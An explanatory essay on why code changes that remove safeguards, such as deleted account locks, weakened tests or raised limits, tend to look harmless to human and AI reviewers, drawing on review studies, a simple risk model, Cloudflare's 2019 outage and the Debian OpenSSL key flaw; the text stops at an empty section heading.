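# Why changes that remove safeguards look harmless to reviewers

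## What a safeguard is and how changes to software are reviewed

In code review, people or programs other than the author examine a change to software before it takes effect. Michael Fagan set out the first formal version in 1976, with moderated meetings, fixed roles and written checklists. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace how lighter forms replaced that process, first by email and later on websites such as GitHub, where a reviewer reads a change alone and comments on single lines. Language models now do part of this reading.

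Most software changes add or alter something, but some remove a protection, such as when a developer deletes a test, switches off a log or raises a limit. The change may be only a few lines long, and the software usually keeps working afterwards, sometimes for years. This raises the question of whether human and automatic reviewers rate such changes as safer than they are.

### One change, from proposal to release

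Suppose that a shop's website locks a customer's account after several wrong passwords. Customers complain, and a developer takes the lock out. The change looks like this:

```diff
 def log_in(username, password):
     """Return a session, or an error message."""
     account = find_account(username)
-    if account.recent_failures >= MAX_ATTEMPTS:
-        lock(account)
-        return "Account locked. Contact support."
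     if password_matches(account, password):
         return open_session(account)
     account.recent_failures += 1
```

This display is a diff. A minus sign marks a line that the change removes, and a plus sign would mark an added one. The other lines are unchanged and provide context. Git, the program that most projects use to record changes, prints three unchanged lines on either side by default, according to Git's *diff-context-options* (2025). A reader of this diff can therefore see the password check but not the value of `MAX_ATTEMPTS`, nor whether some other program in front of the website also limits guessing. The last line gives one clue, because the website still counts failures even though no line shown here uses the count any more.

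The developer puts the diff up for review as a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, this is a page that brings together the description, the comments, the results of automatic checks and the diff. The name varies. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) lists "changelist" at Google, "patch" in most open-source projects and "diff" at Facebook, where the word means the whole proposed change as well as its display. In this case the description reads "Stop locking customers out; support spends hours a week undoing this." This is true but doesn't mention password guessing. Many developers write less. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of 333,001 pull requests in which 34% of the descriptions were empty.

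Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. CI will stop this change only if someone has written a test that enters too many wrong passwords and checks that the login is refused. Without such a test, every check passes and the page shows green ticks.

The human reviewer now has a favourable description of the change, three deleted lines and the ticks. She can open the rest of the code and look for what depended on the lock, but Kamalı and colleagues judge that tracing effects by hand through distant parts of a system is rarely feasible in the time a review allows. They also cite a study of the Mozilla project, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were later approved, and a study of five large projects, in which 64.7% of pull requests went through review without a comment.

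An AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on it, may review the change before she does. GitHub's Copilot usually takes less than 30 seconds and by default leaves only a comment, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review*. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to count its approval towards the number a project requires, and to choose the files for which it counts. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this feature as a preview that is off by default. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists one approving review and passing CI checks as common conditions for merging a change into the main code. In a project that requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's, the login change could be merged without a second person reading it.

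*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed over 535,000 diffs and landed (merged) over 331,000 of them. A trained model gives each change a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person can skip the wait for human review only if its score is among the lowest 5%. An AI reviewer must also sort everything in the change into safe categories, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. "Dead code removal", the deletion of code that nothing uses, is a safe category, while an authentication bypass counts as a risk and sends the change to a person. The system's handling of the three login lines would depend on which of those descriptions the AI reviewer applied to them.

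After merging a change, engineers release it, often to a small share of users first, a step called a canary. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company where engineers submit tens of thousands of diffs a day. All go through tests, review and canaries, and a small fraction still cause outages. A canary would help little with the login change. Honest customers would log in as before, with fewer complaints, and there would be no harm to measure unless someone happened to be guessing passwords that day.

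### Safeguards and removals

The account lock plays no part in a successful login and matters only when something else has gone wrong, such as when a customer has picked a weak password and an attacker is trying common ones. A safeguard, in this sense, is a part of a system that prevents, limits or reveals a failure elsewhere. The definition depends on what the code does, so the same kind of code can be a safeguard in one place and not in another. For example, a log of failed logins is a safeguard because it can reveal an attack, but a log of the shoe colours customers choose probably isn't.

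MITRE's *CWE-307*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a break-in at Twitter in January 2009 that shows the harm a limit on login attempts guards against. The server had no such limit, so an attacker could try large numbers of common words until one matched a support employee's password. The attacker then used that account to reach 33 accounts of celebrities and politicians. The entry does not say that anyone had removed a limit, but the risk is the same whatever the reason for its absence. NIST, the US standards institute, now requires systems that check passwords to limit failed attempts.

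A removal is a change that deletes, disables or weakens a safeguard. An assertion is the line in a test that specifies the result the program must give. A monitor is a program that watches a running system and raises an alert when a measurement looks wrong. The following examples from the login service show each of the main kinds of removal.

| Removal | Example | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
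| Deleted test | A developer deletes the test that enters too many wrong passwords | The warning that a later change has broken the lock |
| Weakened assertion | The test still enters them, but now accepts any reply instead of demanding a refusal | The same warning, although the test still runs and passes |
| Disabled log | The service stops recording failed logins | The record of which accounts an attacker tried |
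| Loosened setting | `MAX_ATTEMPTS` goes from 5 to 5,000 | Most of the protection, with the code of the lock intact |
| Removed monitor | The team deletes an alert for 1,000 failed logins a minute | Notice of an attack while it is going on |

MITRE's catalogue lists a real case similar to the loosened setting, in which a network operating system's limit on connections was so high that it allowed password guessing.

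Only some of these changes shorten the code. A removal can even consist entirely of new lines:

```diff
     account = find_account(username)
+    if account.is_partner:
+        account.recent_failures = 0
     if account.recent_failures >= MAX_ATTEMPTS:
```

Here the developer has added an exception for business partners. The lock is still there, but for a partner's account the count returns to zero just before the website checks it, so an attacker can keep guessing indefinitely. Because the change deletes no lines, a tool that looks for deleted lines would miss it.

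Deleting code often removes no protection, as when a programmer deletes a function that no other code calls. Adams and colleagues report that clean-up work of this general kind, including refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and removing dead code, makes up over 14% of diffs at Meta. Reviewers would waste a good deal of time if they treated every deletion as a threat.

Reviewers also can't always tell from the diff which kind of deletion it is. Suppose a gateway in front of the shop's website already blocks anyone who enters five wrong passwords, on every route by which a login can arrive. The developer's three deleted lines were then a duplicate, and removing them takes away little more than a second line of defence. If there is no gateway, the diff is identical, but the deleted lines were the only thing stopping an attacker.

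### Unnoticed, misunderstood or underrated

A reviewer may approve the login change because she didn't notice the deleted lines, because she thought they only produced an annoying message, or because she knew what they were for but thought nobody would bother to attack a shoe shop. The approval looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A highlighted warning helps when the reviewer hasn't noticed the removal, and an explanation helps when she has misunderstood it. Neither does much when she underestimates a danger she already knows about.

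*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that partly separates failing to notice a vulnerability from failing to understand it. The researchers asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines in which the program failed to check user input. In one version, the unchecked text went straight into a database query, a well-known weakness called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted any whole number, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again.

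| | SQL injection | Unchecked number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at first review | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Found after the warning | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Never found | 15 | 45 | 60 |

The 20 who succeeded on the second look evidently had the knowledge but had not been applying it; several said they had been reading for ordinary correctness. It is less clear why the other 60 missed the vulnerability. Some said they lacked the knowledge, some said they had not paid attention, and some had mistaken an ordinary bug, planted as a control, for the vulnerability. Both flaws come from the same omission, but only one is associated with a famous attack, so the gap between the columns suggests that detection depends a lot on whether reviewers recognize the flaw. However, these reviewers were looking at new code that had never contained the check. A deleted check might be easier to catch because the diff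 marks the removed lines.

AI reviewers often examine vulnerable code without identifying the flaw. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 historical changes to review, nearly all of which had introduced a real vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model raised a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different fault. Some of these comments probably landed in the right file by chance, since the diff nearly always included it. Still, few of the misses happened because the model never opened the right code.

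A reviewer can make the same error and still reach the correct verdict. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that blocked a pull request lacking a check on who owned the data, but gave as its reason an unrelated problem with how the page displayed a secret. This review would count as a success in a tally of blocked changes, even though an author could fix the display as requested and resubmit the code with the ownership check still missing.

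Both experiments measured whether reviewers found a flaw and could explain it, but not how dangerous they thought it was, so the results can't show whether reviewers underrated it.

### The claim in testable form

Reviewers may well approve deletions more readily than additions, and they may be right to if most deletions are clean-up. They are biased only if their risk ratings differ from the actual risk. The claim therefore has to be that, when two changes have equal expected harm, reviewers give the one that removes a safeguard a lower risk rating.

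Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all the outcomes. If deleting the account lock brings a 2% chance of a $500,000 break-in, and a new payment feature brings a 20% chance of a $50,000 outage, each change has an expected harm of $10,000. The claim would hold if reviewers, over many such pairs, rated the deletions 2 out of 10 for risk and the features 5. Equal ratings would count against it, and higher ratings for the deletions would support the opposite claim.

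Records of past decisions can't replace such a test. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 attempts by AI coding agents to make software faster. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the attempts that maintainers merged and 15% in those they rejected, and the difference persisted in comparisons within the same agent or the same project. This hints that maintainers favor changes that delete code, though the shorter, simpler code may just have been better. But the deleted lines were seldom chosen because they were safeguards, all the changes were meant to improve speed, and nobody estimated the harm each might do.

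In the same study, maintainers accepted 70% of fixes from agents with a good record in the project and 31–37% from those with a poor record or none. Acceptance varied even more between projects, from 33% to 84%, depending on how often the project had merged other work by agents. For a fair test, both changes in a pair should therefore carry the same author's name and belong to the same part of the same system, where the same reviewers and rules apply.

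Some researchers measure the size of a code change by counting only added lines, arguing that adding code is generally harder than deleting it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Monstrous* (2024) repeats this argument. By that measure, the login change has a size of zero. A fair comparison would match two changes on the total number of lines added and deleted, and on the number of files in which the fault lies. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in one file, but under four in ten when it lay in five or more.

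The stated purpose must match as well, since "remove obsolete lock" and "add new login method" can give reviewers different expectations before they look at the code. For the shop, both descriptions could give fewer lockouts as the purpose. One change would delete the three lines, and the other would add three that let customers log in through an emailed link that never expires. Matching the expected harm of the two changes is harder, and would depend on someone's estimate.

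An easier experiment avoids the estimate. Instead of deleting the lock, the developer could add a line that sets every customer's failure count to zero just before the check. If no other code reads the count, an attacker would face the same website either way, so the two changes are equally harmful. However, both changes remove the safeguard, so a difference in ratings would show only that reviewers respond to whether lines are added or deleted.

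## Why removing a safeguard usually breaks nothing at first

A canary release would not reveal the removal of the shop's account lock unless an attack happened to come that day. Passing tests, a running service and a lack of customer complaints are similarly weak evidence about the loss of a safeguard, though they are good evidence about things that happen every day.

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gives a household example of the problem. She imagines that her husband always fills the car's tank before coming home, so she never checks the gauge. One day he doesn't fill it, and she runs out of fuel far from a gas station. She had learned from the earlier trips only that she didn't need to look.

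### How long the harm takes to show

A simple model gives a sense of the delay. Suppose that faults of the kind a safeguard exists to catch arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that the safeguard catches a share *c* of them. A fault here could be an attack, a bug or a failing disk. Once the safeguard is gone, the faults it would have caught do harm instead, at a rate of *r* × *c* a year. If they arrive independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is exp(−*rct*). The chance that harm shows within that time is therefore:

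**1 − exp(−*rct*)**

Suppose the shop faces two attacks a year that would break into an account without a lock, and the lock stops 90% of them. Then *r* is 2, *c* is 0.9, and removing the lock adds an average of 1.8 break-ins a year.

| Time since the removal | Chance that harm has shown |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.5% |
| Two weeks | 7% |
| Three months | 36% |
| One year | 83% |
| Two years | 97% |

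This removal is almost certain to cause a break-in within two years, but there is a 93% chance that none happens in the first two weeks. Even after four months, when the developer and the reviewer are working on other things, the removal is more likely than not to look harmless.

Ordinary use exposes a faulty new feature much faster than a missing safeguard. Suppose a developer lets customers log in through an emailed link, and a bug makes 1% of those logins fail. If 1,000 customers use the link each day, about ten logins fail on the first day. By the same formula, with 3,650 failures a year in place of 1.8, the chance that none fails that day is roughly 1 in 22,000.

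A period without problems should therefore reassure a reviewer much more about the feature than about the removal. Suppose she thinks the lock was equally likely to be vital or to duplicate another protection. Two weeks without a break-in should raise her confidence that it was a duplicate from 50% to only 52%, because a break-in was unlikely in that time either way. If she is equally unsure whether the new feature has the bug, a single day without a failed login should leave her almost certain that it doesn't.

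If an input check rejects a malformed request every minute, deleting it will probably cause trouble within minutes, and the team will put it back. The removals that last are mostly of safeguards that seldom act, but the rare events they guard against can be very damaging. If serious attacks come once every ten years instead of twice a year, the chance of harm within two years of removing the lock falls to 16%, and most teams would conclude that they had been right to remove it.

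The rates in this example are invented, and few teams could estimate them for their own safeguards. The model also assumes that the rate stays constant, but attackers may well come more often once they discover that a site has no lock. For a deleted test, *r* is the rate at which programmers make the mistakes it would have caught, so the delay depends on how often anyone edits that code. The model also assumes that people notice harm as soon as it happens, but a 2006 deletion in Debian's version of the OpenSSL encryption library produced weak keys that nobody noticed until 2008.

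### When other safeguards remain

So far the lock has been the shop's only protection. Most important systems have several, which *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) describes as a series of shields that normally turn operations away from accidents. Suppose the shop has an account lock, a limit on guesses at the gateway, and a check on logins from unfamiliar devices, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they are independent, so that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. The table shows the effect of removing them one at a time, again with two attacks a year.

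| Safeguards left | Attacks that get through | Average time between break-ins | Chance of a break-in within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% | 500 years | 0.4% |
| Two | 1% | 50 years | 4% |
| One | 10% | 5 years | 33% |
| None | 100% | 6 months | 98% |

Removing one of the three safeguards raises the share of attacks that get through from 0.1% to 1%. The risk is ten times higher, but the shop would still wait 50 years on average for a break-in, so developers will almost never notice the difference from experience. A removal that leaves two sound safeguards is much less dangerous than one that leaves none, but the next developer to remove one can correctly point out that nothing happened last time. After two removals, the risk is a hundred times what it was originally, and there is still a more than 80% chance that the following year will pass without a break-in.

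The multiplication works only if the safeguards are independent, and they often aren't. One reason is that the same attack can defeat all of them. Suppose that half of the attacks each safeguard misses, or 5% of all attacks, are ones that none of the three can detect, such as those by someone who already has the right password and a copy of the customer's device settings. About 5% of attacks then get through, which is fifty times the calculated figure. Removing one safeguard raises this only to 5.3%, so the removal matters less than it would if the safeguards were independent.

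Safeguards can also depend on a common part. If all three of the shop's protections use the same count of failed logins, a line of code that resets the count disables them all, and the share of attacks that get through could rise from 0.1% to 100%. A reviewer who approved that line because they expected the other two safeguards to keep working would be wrong.

A single decision can also lead people to remove several safeguards. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes how this happened at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which in December 1984 released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, that killed at least 2,000 people. The operating manual required the plant to refrigerate the chemical to 5°C or below, and an alarm was supposed to sound at 11°C. The plant turned off the refrigeration to save money, and the chemical then usually stood at nearly 20°C. Managers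 raised the alarm threshold to 20°C, and staff stopped logging the tank temperatures. Water later got into a tank and set off a reaction that the refrigeration should have restrained. Each step made some sense given the one before, since an alarm set at 11°C would have sounded all the time. But multiplying the separate chances of the refrigeration, the alarm and the log failing would have given a meaninglessly small number, because one attempt to cut costs had removed all three.

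Extra safeguards can cause accidents too. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium fitted as an additional safety device led to a near meltdown in 1966. The table leaves out this risk, so it can make removing a safeguard look worse than it is.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2, 2019

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, passing on traffic and blocking attacks. A program called a web application firewall does part of this work by comparing each incoming request with a list of rules. Many of the rules contain regular expressions (patterns for recognizing text). *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by the company's chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming (2019), is a postmortem (an organisation's written explanation of an incident) that describes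 how one of these patterns stopped most of the traffic on the network.

The pattern contained a sequence meaning "any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text." The matching program tried one way of dividing up the request and, if that failed, went back and tried another. This is called backtracking, and the work grows much faster than the length of the text. The program takes 23 steps to match `x=x`, 555 to match a string with twenty x's after the equals sign, and 4,067 to establish that twenty x's with no equals sign don't match. Real web requests are far longer than these strings, so they can take many more steps.

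Cloudflare once had a protection against patterns that use too much processor time. Some weeks before the outage, engineers removed the protection by mistake while refactoring the firewall to use less processor time. The firewall kept working. Then, on July 2, an engineer added a rule to catch attacks that slip malicious scripts into web pages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | The engineer merges the approved pull request |
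| 13:37 | The automatic build and tests pass |
| 13:42 | The new rule goes out to the whole network |
| 13:45 | The first alert reports a fault in the firewall |
| 14:00 | Engineers identify the firewall as the cause and rule out an attack |
| 14:07 | They switch the firewall off worldwide |
| 14:09 | Traffic and processor use return to normal |
| 14:52 | They switch the firewall back on, with a fix in place |

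Visitors to sites that used Cloudflare saw error pages for 27 minutes. At one point the company had lost 80% of its traffic. It was Cloudflare's first global outage in six years.

The new rule had passed every required check. A reviewer had approved it, and the request to deploy it included plans for releasing and undoing it. The tests sent the firewall a huge collection of web requests to confirm that it blocked attacks and let harmless requests through. The rule also went out in a "simulate" mode, in which it examined real traffic but blocked nothing. That would have protected customers from a rule that blocked the wrong visitors, but the servers still had to run the rule's pattern, and running it overloaded them.

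None of the tests measured processor use. Timing them wouldn't have helped either. Graham-Cumming found in the logs that they took no longer with the new rule than without it, so evidently none of the test requests made the pattern backtrack badly enough to notice. Such tests would also have missed the earlier removal of the limit on runaway patterns, because the firewall would have given the same answers with or without the limit until a pattern ran away. Catching the removal would have required a test that ran a deliberately bad pattern and checked that the firewall cut it off.

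Cloudflare normally releases software in stages, first to a location that only its employees use, then to some non-paying customers, then to three canary locations and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond to new attacks within seconds. A staged release would probably have caught the bad rule, since processors would have reached full load in the first location with enough real traffic. It would probably not have caught the removal of the limit, because the existing rules ran well enough without it.

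The postmortem lists eleven causes. The first is the badly written pattern and the second is the removal of the protection. The next three are a pattern-matching program with no guaranteed limit on its work, tests that couldn't detect excessive processor use, and a procedure that let a non-urgent rule go everywhere at once. The other six concern the slow response and customers' loss of access to their own controls. One of those six was a safeguard, a security feature that had cancelled the logins of engineers who seldom used the internal control panel, so some of them couldn't get in when they were needed.

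Graham-Cumming doesn't rank the causes, and he warns against settling on only one, but putting the protection back is first on his list of repairs. In a statement published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare had blamed "a single misconfigured rule", which pointed only to the change that added something. The habit of blaming only additions matters when companies use incident records to train risk scores.

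Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside analysis of the postmortem, asks why this hadn't happened before. Perhaps no engineer had ever written such a bad pattern, or perhaps some had and the old protection had handled them. The postmortem doesn't settle this, but it reports 476 requests to change firewall rules in the 60 days before its publication, or about 55 a week. At that rate, each uneventful week after the refactoring would have looked like dozens of successful tests of the new code, even though only a runaway pattern could have exposed the missing protection.

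The case is good evidence that removing a safeguard can have no effect for weeks and then help to cause a serious failure. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, because Graham-Cumming doesn't describe the review of the refactoring. It isn't clear whether a reviewer saw the deleted protection and thought it unimportant, or never noticed it. He also says only that the protection "would have helped" to prevent the excessive processor use, so it isn't clear how much of the outage it would have stopped.

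### Reason's account of latent conditions

Safety researchers had described this pattern in other industries long before. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, James Reason (1990) divided the human failures that contribute to disasters into active and latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations that do harm immediately, and they usually come from people at the controls, such as pilots or train drivers. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences "may lie dormant for a long time," until they combine with a local trigger and get past the system's defences. They are most likely to come from designers, managers and maintenance staff. At Cloudflare, removing the limit was a latent failure and the new rule was the trigger.

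Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, compared latent failures to germs that live in the body and cause illness only when stress or a toxin lets them. He argued that accidents are more likely in a system with more latent failures, and that complex systems have more of them, although simple systems need fewer to fail because they have fewer defences. Since nobody can foresee every trigger, he thought safety specialists would achieve more by looking for the latent failures. He later preferred the term "latent conditions." *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that the engineer John Wreathall suggested it to him because a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

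Reason also argued that organisations let their defences decay because money spent on production brings quick and clear results. Feedback about safety is mostly an absence of bad events, and it is intermittent and often misleading. The shop's managers, for example, learn of the drop in complaints within days but hear nothing about the missing protection. He added that operators often disable defences for seemingly sensible purposes. At Chernobyl, a test plan required them to switch off the emergency cooling system.

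Reason's evidence was an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. At least 92% were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. These figures support his view that the people at the controls are seldom the main source of trouble. They don't measure how often a latent weakness leads to an accident, because the analysis left out weaknesses that never contributed to an event.

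Reason's idea became famous as the Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson, one of its harshest critics, argues in *Safety III* that it only redraws an older theory in which accidents are chains of events, each necessary and sufficient for the next. She finds the term "latent failure" unclear, because engineers already distinguish a failure from the faulty state it leaves behind. In an earlier paper, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. *Pure reason*, an essay on the New Zealand website Safeguard, adds that the picture is static and can't show how defences gradually wear away.

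Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that the model is not a domino model, because when one barrier fails, the next is expected to hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. He adds that the model includes causes that go back years, as latent conditions. He concedes that barriers are often not fully independent, but says that this "is not the fault of the model."

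Hopkins is right about the dominoes. Reason's 1990 paper calls each factor "necessary but singly insufficient," and at Cloudflare the missing limit didn't cause an engineer to write a bad pattern. The objection about independence is harder to dismiss. Any calculation that multiplies one barrier's chance of failure by another's, including the one for the shop, assumes that the barriers fail independently, although the picture of the cheese does not. Bhopal shows why it is risky to trust such a number without asking what the barriers have in common.

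Reason himself called the comparison with germs "far from being a workable theory" and thought it would fail if people could recognize latent failures only after an accident. He later acknowledged, in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce, that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model. The model is therefore better at explaining why a removal can stay harmless for long than at predicting which removals will end badly. But code review offers an unusually good chance to find a latent condition early. A poor management decision may leave no clear trace, but deleting a safeguard usually leaves a diff, with a date and an author, that someone can examine before the change takes effect.

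## What a reviewer can see in a deletion

A diff shows deleted code as plainly as added code. In the shop's login change, the three lines of the account lock appear with minus signs, and a reviewer can read what they did. She usually can't see why they were there. Perhaps a programmer added the lock after a break-in and explained it in a bug report that the pull request doesn't link to. Another page may list locked accounts for the fraud team, and it will be empty after this change. The code also has no record of the attacks that the lock stopped.

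A diff tells a reviewer more about added code than about deleted code, though both can have effects beyond it. She can read a new function line by line and check that it matches its description. A deletion gives her no new code to trace, so she has to work out what the unchanged code will do without the missing lines. According to Kamalı and colleagues, unrelated work in the same pull request makes reviewing even harder because it can hide a critical change.

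### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

The best-known example of this problem comes from Debian, a version of Linux whose maintainers package and adapt other people's software. One package is OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so OpenSSL collects unpredictable data in a pool and scrambles it to produce random numbers. In *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, Russ Cox (2008) explains how a Debian maintainer stopped data from entering that pool while trying to silence a warning.

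The warning came from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. It reported that OpenSSL was reading uninitialised memory, memory the program had not yet written to. This is usually a bug, but OpenSSL's developers had done it on purpose. They reasoned that leftover data might make the pool slightly less predictable and couldn't make it worse. But the warnings were a nuisance to programmers who used OpenSSL, because they buried reports of real errors.

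The maintainer traced the warnings to two lines in one file. As a diff, removing them would look roughly like this:

```diff
 (line 247)
-    MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

 (line 467)
 #ifndef PURIFY
-    MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
 #endif
```

Both lines mix the contents of a piece of memory, `buf`, into the pool. They are identical except that the words around the second line let programmers switch it off when they use Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind. The lines belong to different functions, and *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains what each one did.

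| | Line 247 | Line 467 |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | A program supplies data for the pool | A program asks for random bytes |
| What `buf` holds | The supplied data, including random data from the operating system | Whatever happens to be in the memory set aside for the answer |
| Effect of removing it | Supplied data no longer reaches the pool | The pool may become very slightly more predictable |

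Nearly all the useful data arrived through line 247, but the line sometimes received uninitialised memory as well, which is why Valgrind flagged it.

On May 1, 2006, the maintainer wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list. He quoted the two lines, suggested commenting them out so that they would no longer run, and asked what people thought. He wrote, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). The only effect he could see was that the pool might receive a smaller amount of unpredictable data.

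He got two substantive replies. The first came about three hours later, from someone with an OpenSSL address who appeared to be one of the developers: "Not much. If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The second came the next morning from a person outside the project, who also favoured the removal. This person had built OpenSSL with the Purify setting on and seen no warnings. Using that setting would have been a safer fix, because it disables only the harmless line. According to Cox, the user who first reported the warnings to Debian also had a correct fix. The maintainer rejected it because other programs triggered similar warnings, and he reasoned that the fault must lie in the function they shared.

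Debian removed both lines from its version of OpenSSL, and from September 2006 its random numbers were no longer safe. As a safeguard against an empty pool, OpenSSL kept a running estimate of how much unpredictable data the pool held and returned an error if the estimate was too low. However, the function that had contained line 247 kept raising the estimate even though it no longer added any data, so OpenSSL did not return the error.

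The only input that still varied much was the process ID, a number Linux gives each running program. The standard program for making SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote machines, could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size. An attacker trying ten keys a second would get through them all in under an hour.

Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian had the same flaw, and users had copied weak keys to machines that had never run the faulty library. Edge reports that the Debian project suspended key-based logins on its own machines and reset every password, in case an attacker had used a weak key to decrypt traffic containing passwords.

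The flaw went unnoticed for almost two years. According to a chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article, the Debian developer Luciano Bello found it by accident, when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates. Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught the flaw, because the output of any single run still looked random and the problem appeared only when someone compared runs. He adds that the process ID helped to hide it, because if every run had produced the same key, people would probably have noticed before the faulty version reached a stable release.

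### Why the removal looked safe

Cox blames the process rather than the people. The code around the two lines was so similar that once a programmer knew one was dispensable, the other seemed dispensable too. The maintainer's email left out the function names, and the developers probably answered without opening the file. Cox thinks a proper review, comparing the old and new versions of the file side by side, would likely have exposed the mistake. He doubts that a few lines of context around each call would have helped, because the two passages look so similar.

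Tim Hudson's experience, described in *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008), supports that doubt. He had handled vulnerability reports for RSA's security software, and he read the patch after Debian had announced the flaw, so he knew that one of the deletions was disastrous. He still missed the difference between the two lines on first reading and found it only after looking at the whole file. A reviewer in 2006, before the flaw was known, would have had less reason to keep looking.

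One of Cox's readers, Jake Nelson, objected that "if it helps with debugging" did not amount to permission to remove the lines from the version everyone uses. Cox replied that he had thought the discussion was about the released version, but agreed that it could have been about a temporary change. Readers of Edge's article had the same argument. One pointed out that the maintainer had asked about removing the lines without limiting the question to debugging. Another answered that the maintainer never posted a patch, so nobody had approved anything.

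The email supports both readings, since it opens with the problem of debugging applications and ends with a general question about removing the lines. If the developers were thinking of a temporary copy, they never judged the change that Debian released, and the case is not an example of reviewers approving a harmful removal. The case is still good evidence that a harmful deletion can look harmless to competent people, because the maintainer and Hudson were mistaken whatever the developers meant. It can't show that deletions are worse than additions in this respect, because two identical lines that do different things could mislead someone reviewing an added line just as easily.

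### Noticing what is absent

A related difficulty is what psychologists call the feature-positive effect, the tendency to learn more readily from the presence of something than from its absence. Suppose an engineer at the shop normally gets a message each night confirming that the backup worked. She would soon learn that an error message means trouble, but she might take much longer to learn that a missing message does too.

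The effect also appears when people weigh evidence. Given clues and two possible explanations, people tend to rely on the clues that are present and neglect what the absent ones imply. The tendency weakens, for example, when the absence of one feature implies the presence of another (an object that isn't red must be some other colour) and people also see the probabilities for both cases written out. By analogy, deleting the shop's login limit leaves nothing in the code for a reviewer to question, whereas raising it from 5 to 5,000 leaves a suspicious number.

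A warning can also help. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, Rassin (2014) reduced the effect by telling participants that the solution to a problem might lie in something being absent.

*Making Absence Visible* (Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people mention missing information in charts. The researchers showed 100 people bar charts of political regimes, incomes and energy production. Each chart included an invented place called E1, where one category was very large and others were missing or tiny. Half the participants saw E1 beside two or three real countries or regions, and the other half saw it beside a single set of bars for the whole world. The researchers first asked how E1 compared with the rest of the chart, then showed the same charts again and asked what seemed to be "missing or notably minimal." A language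 model classified the answers, and its classifications closely matched the judgments of a linguist who checked 120 answers.

| Comparison shown | Mentioned an absence unprompted | Mentioned an absence when asked |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 30.7% | 88.0% |
| Several real places | 50.0% | 91.3% |

The jump between the columns probably overstates how much the question improved people's perception. Participants had already seen the charts once, and anyone asked what is missing will naturally mention something missing. Every chart also had a gap to find, so the experiment couldn't show how often people would report a gap that wasn't there. The difference between the rows is more useful because it comes from unprompted answers. It suggests that people notice an absence more often when they can see examples of what is normally present. The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance,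 although only the energy charts showed a clear difference when the researchers tested topics separately.

If this carries over to code, a reviewer would be more likely to question the removal of the account lock if she could see that the shop's mobile app and staff login still had one. Unlike the missing bars in the charts, though, the deleted lines are on the reviewer's screen, often in red, so the feature-positive effect gives little reason to expect her to overlook them. The effect applies better to what the diff leaves out, such as the explanation for the lock or a test that should have failed.

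A diff marks deleted lines with minus signs, but the resulting file doesn't show that anything was deleted. Suppose a change removes a protection that ran before the password check in a login function. A programmer who opens the function a month later will see only the password check, and will realise that a protection is gone only if she expects one to be there. The removal is easiest to notice during the review, when the diff still shows the deleted lines.

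### Thinking of a deletion and judging one

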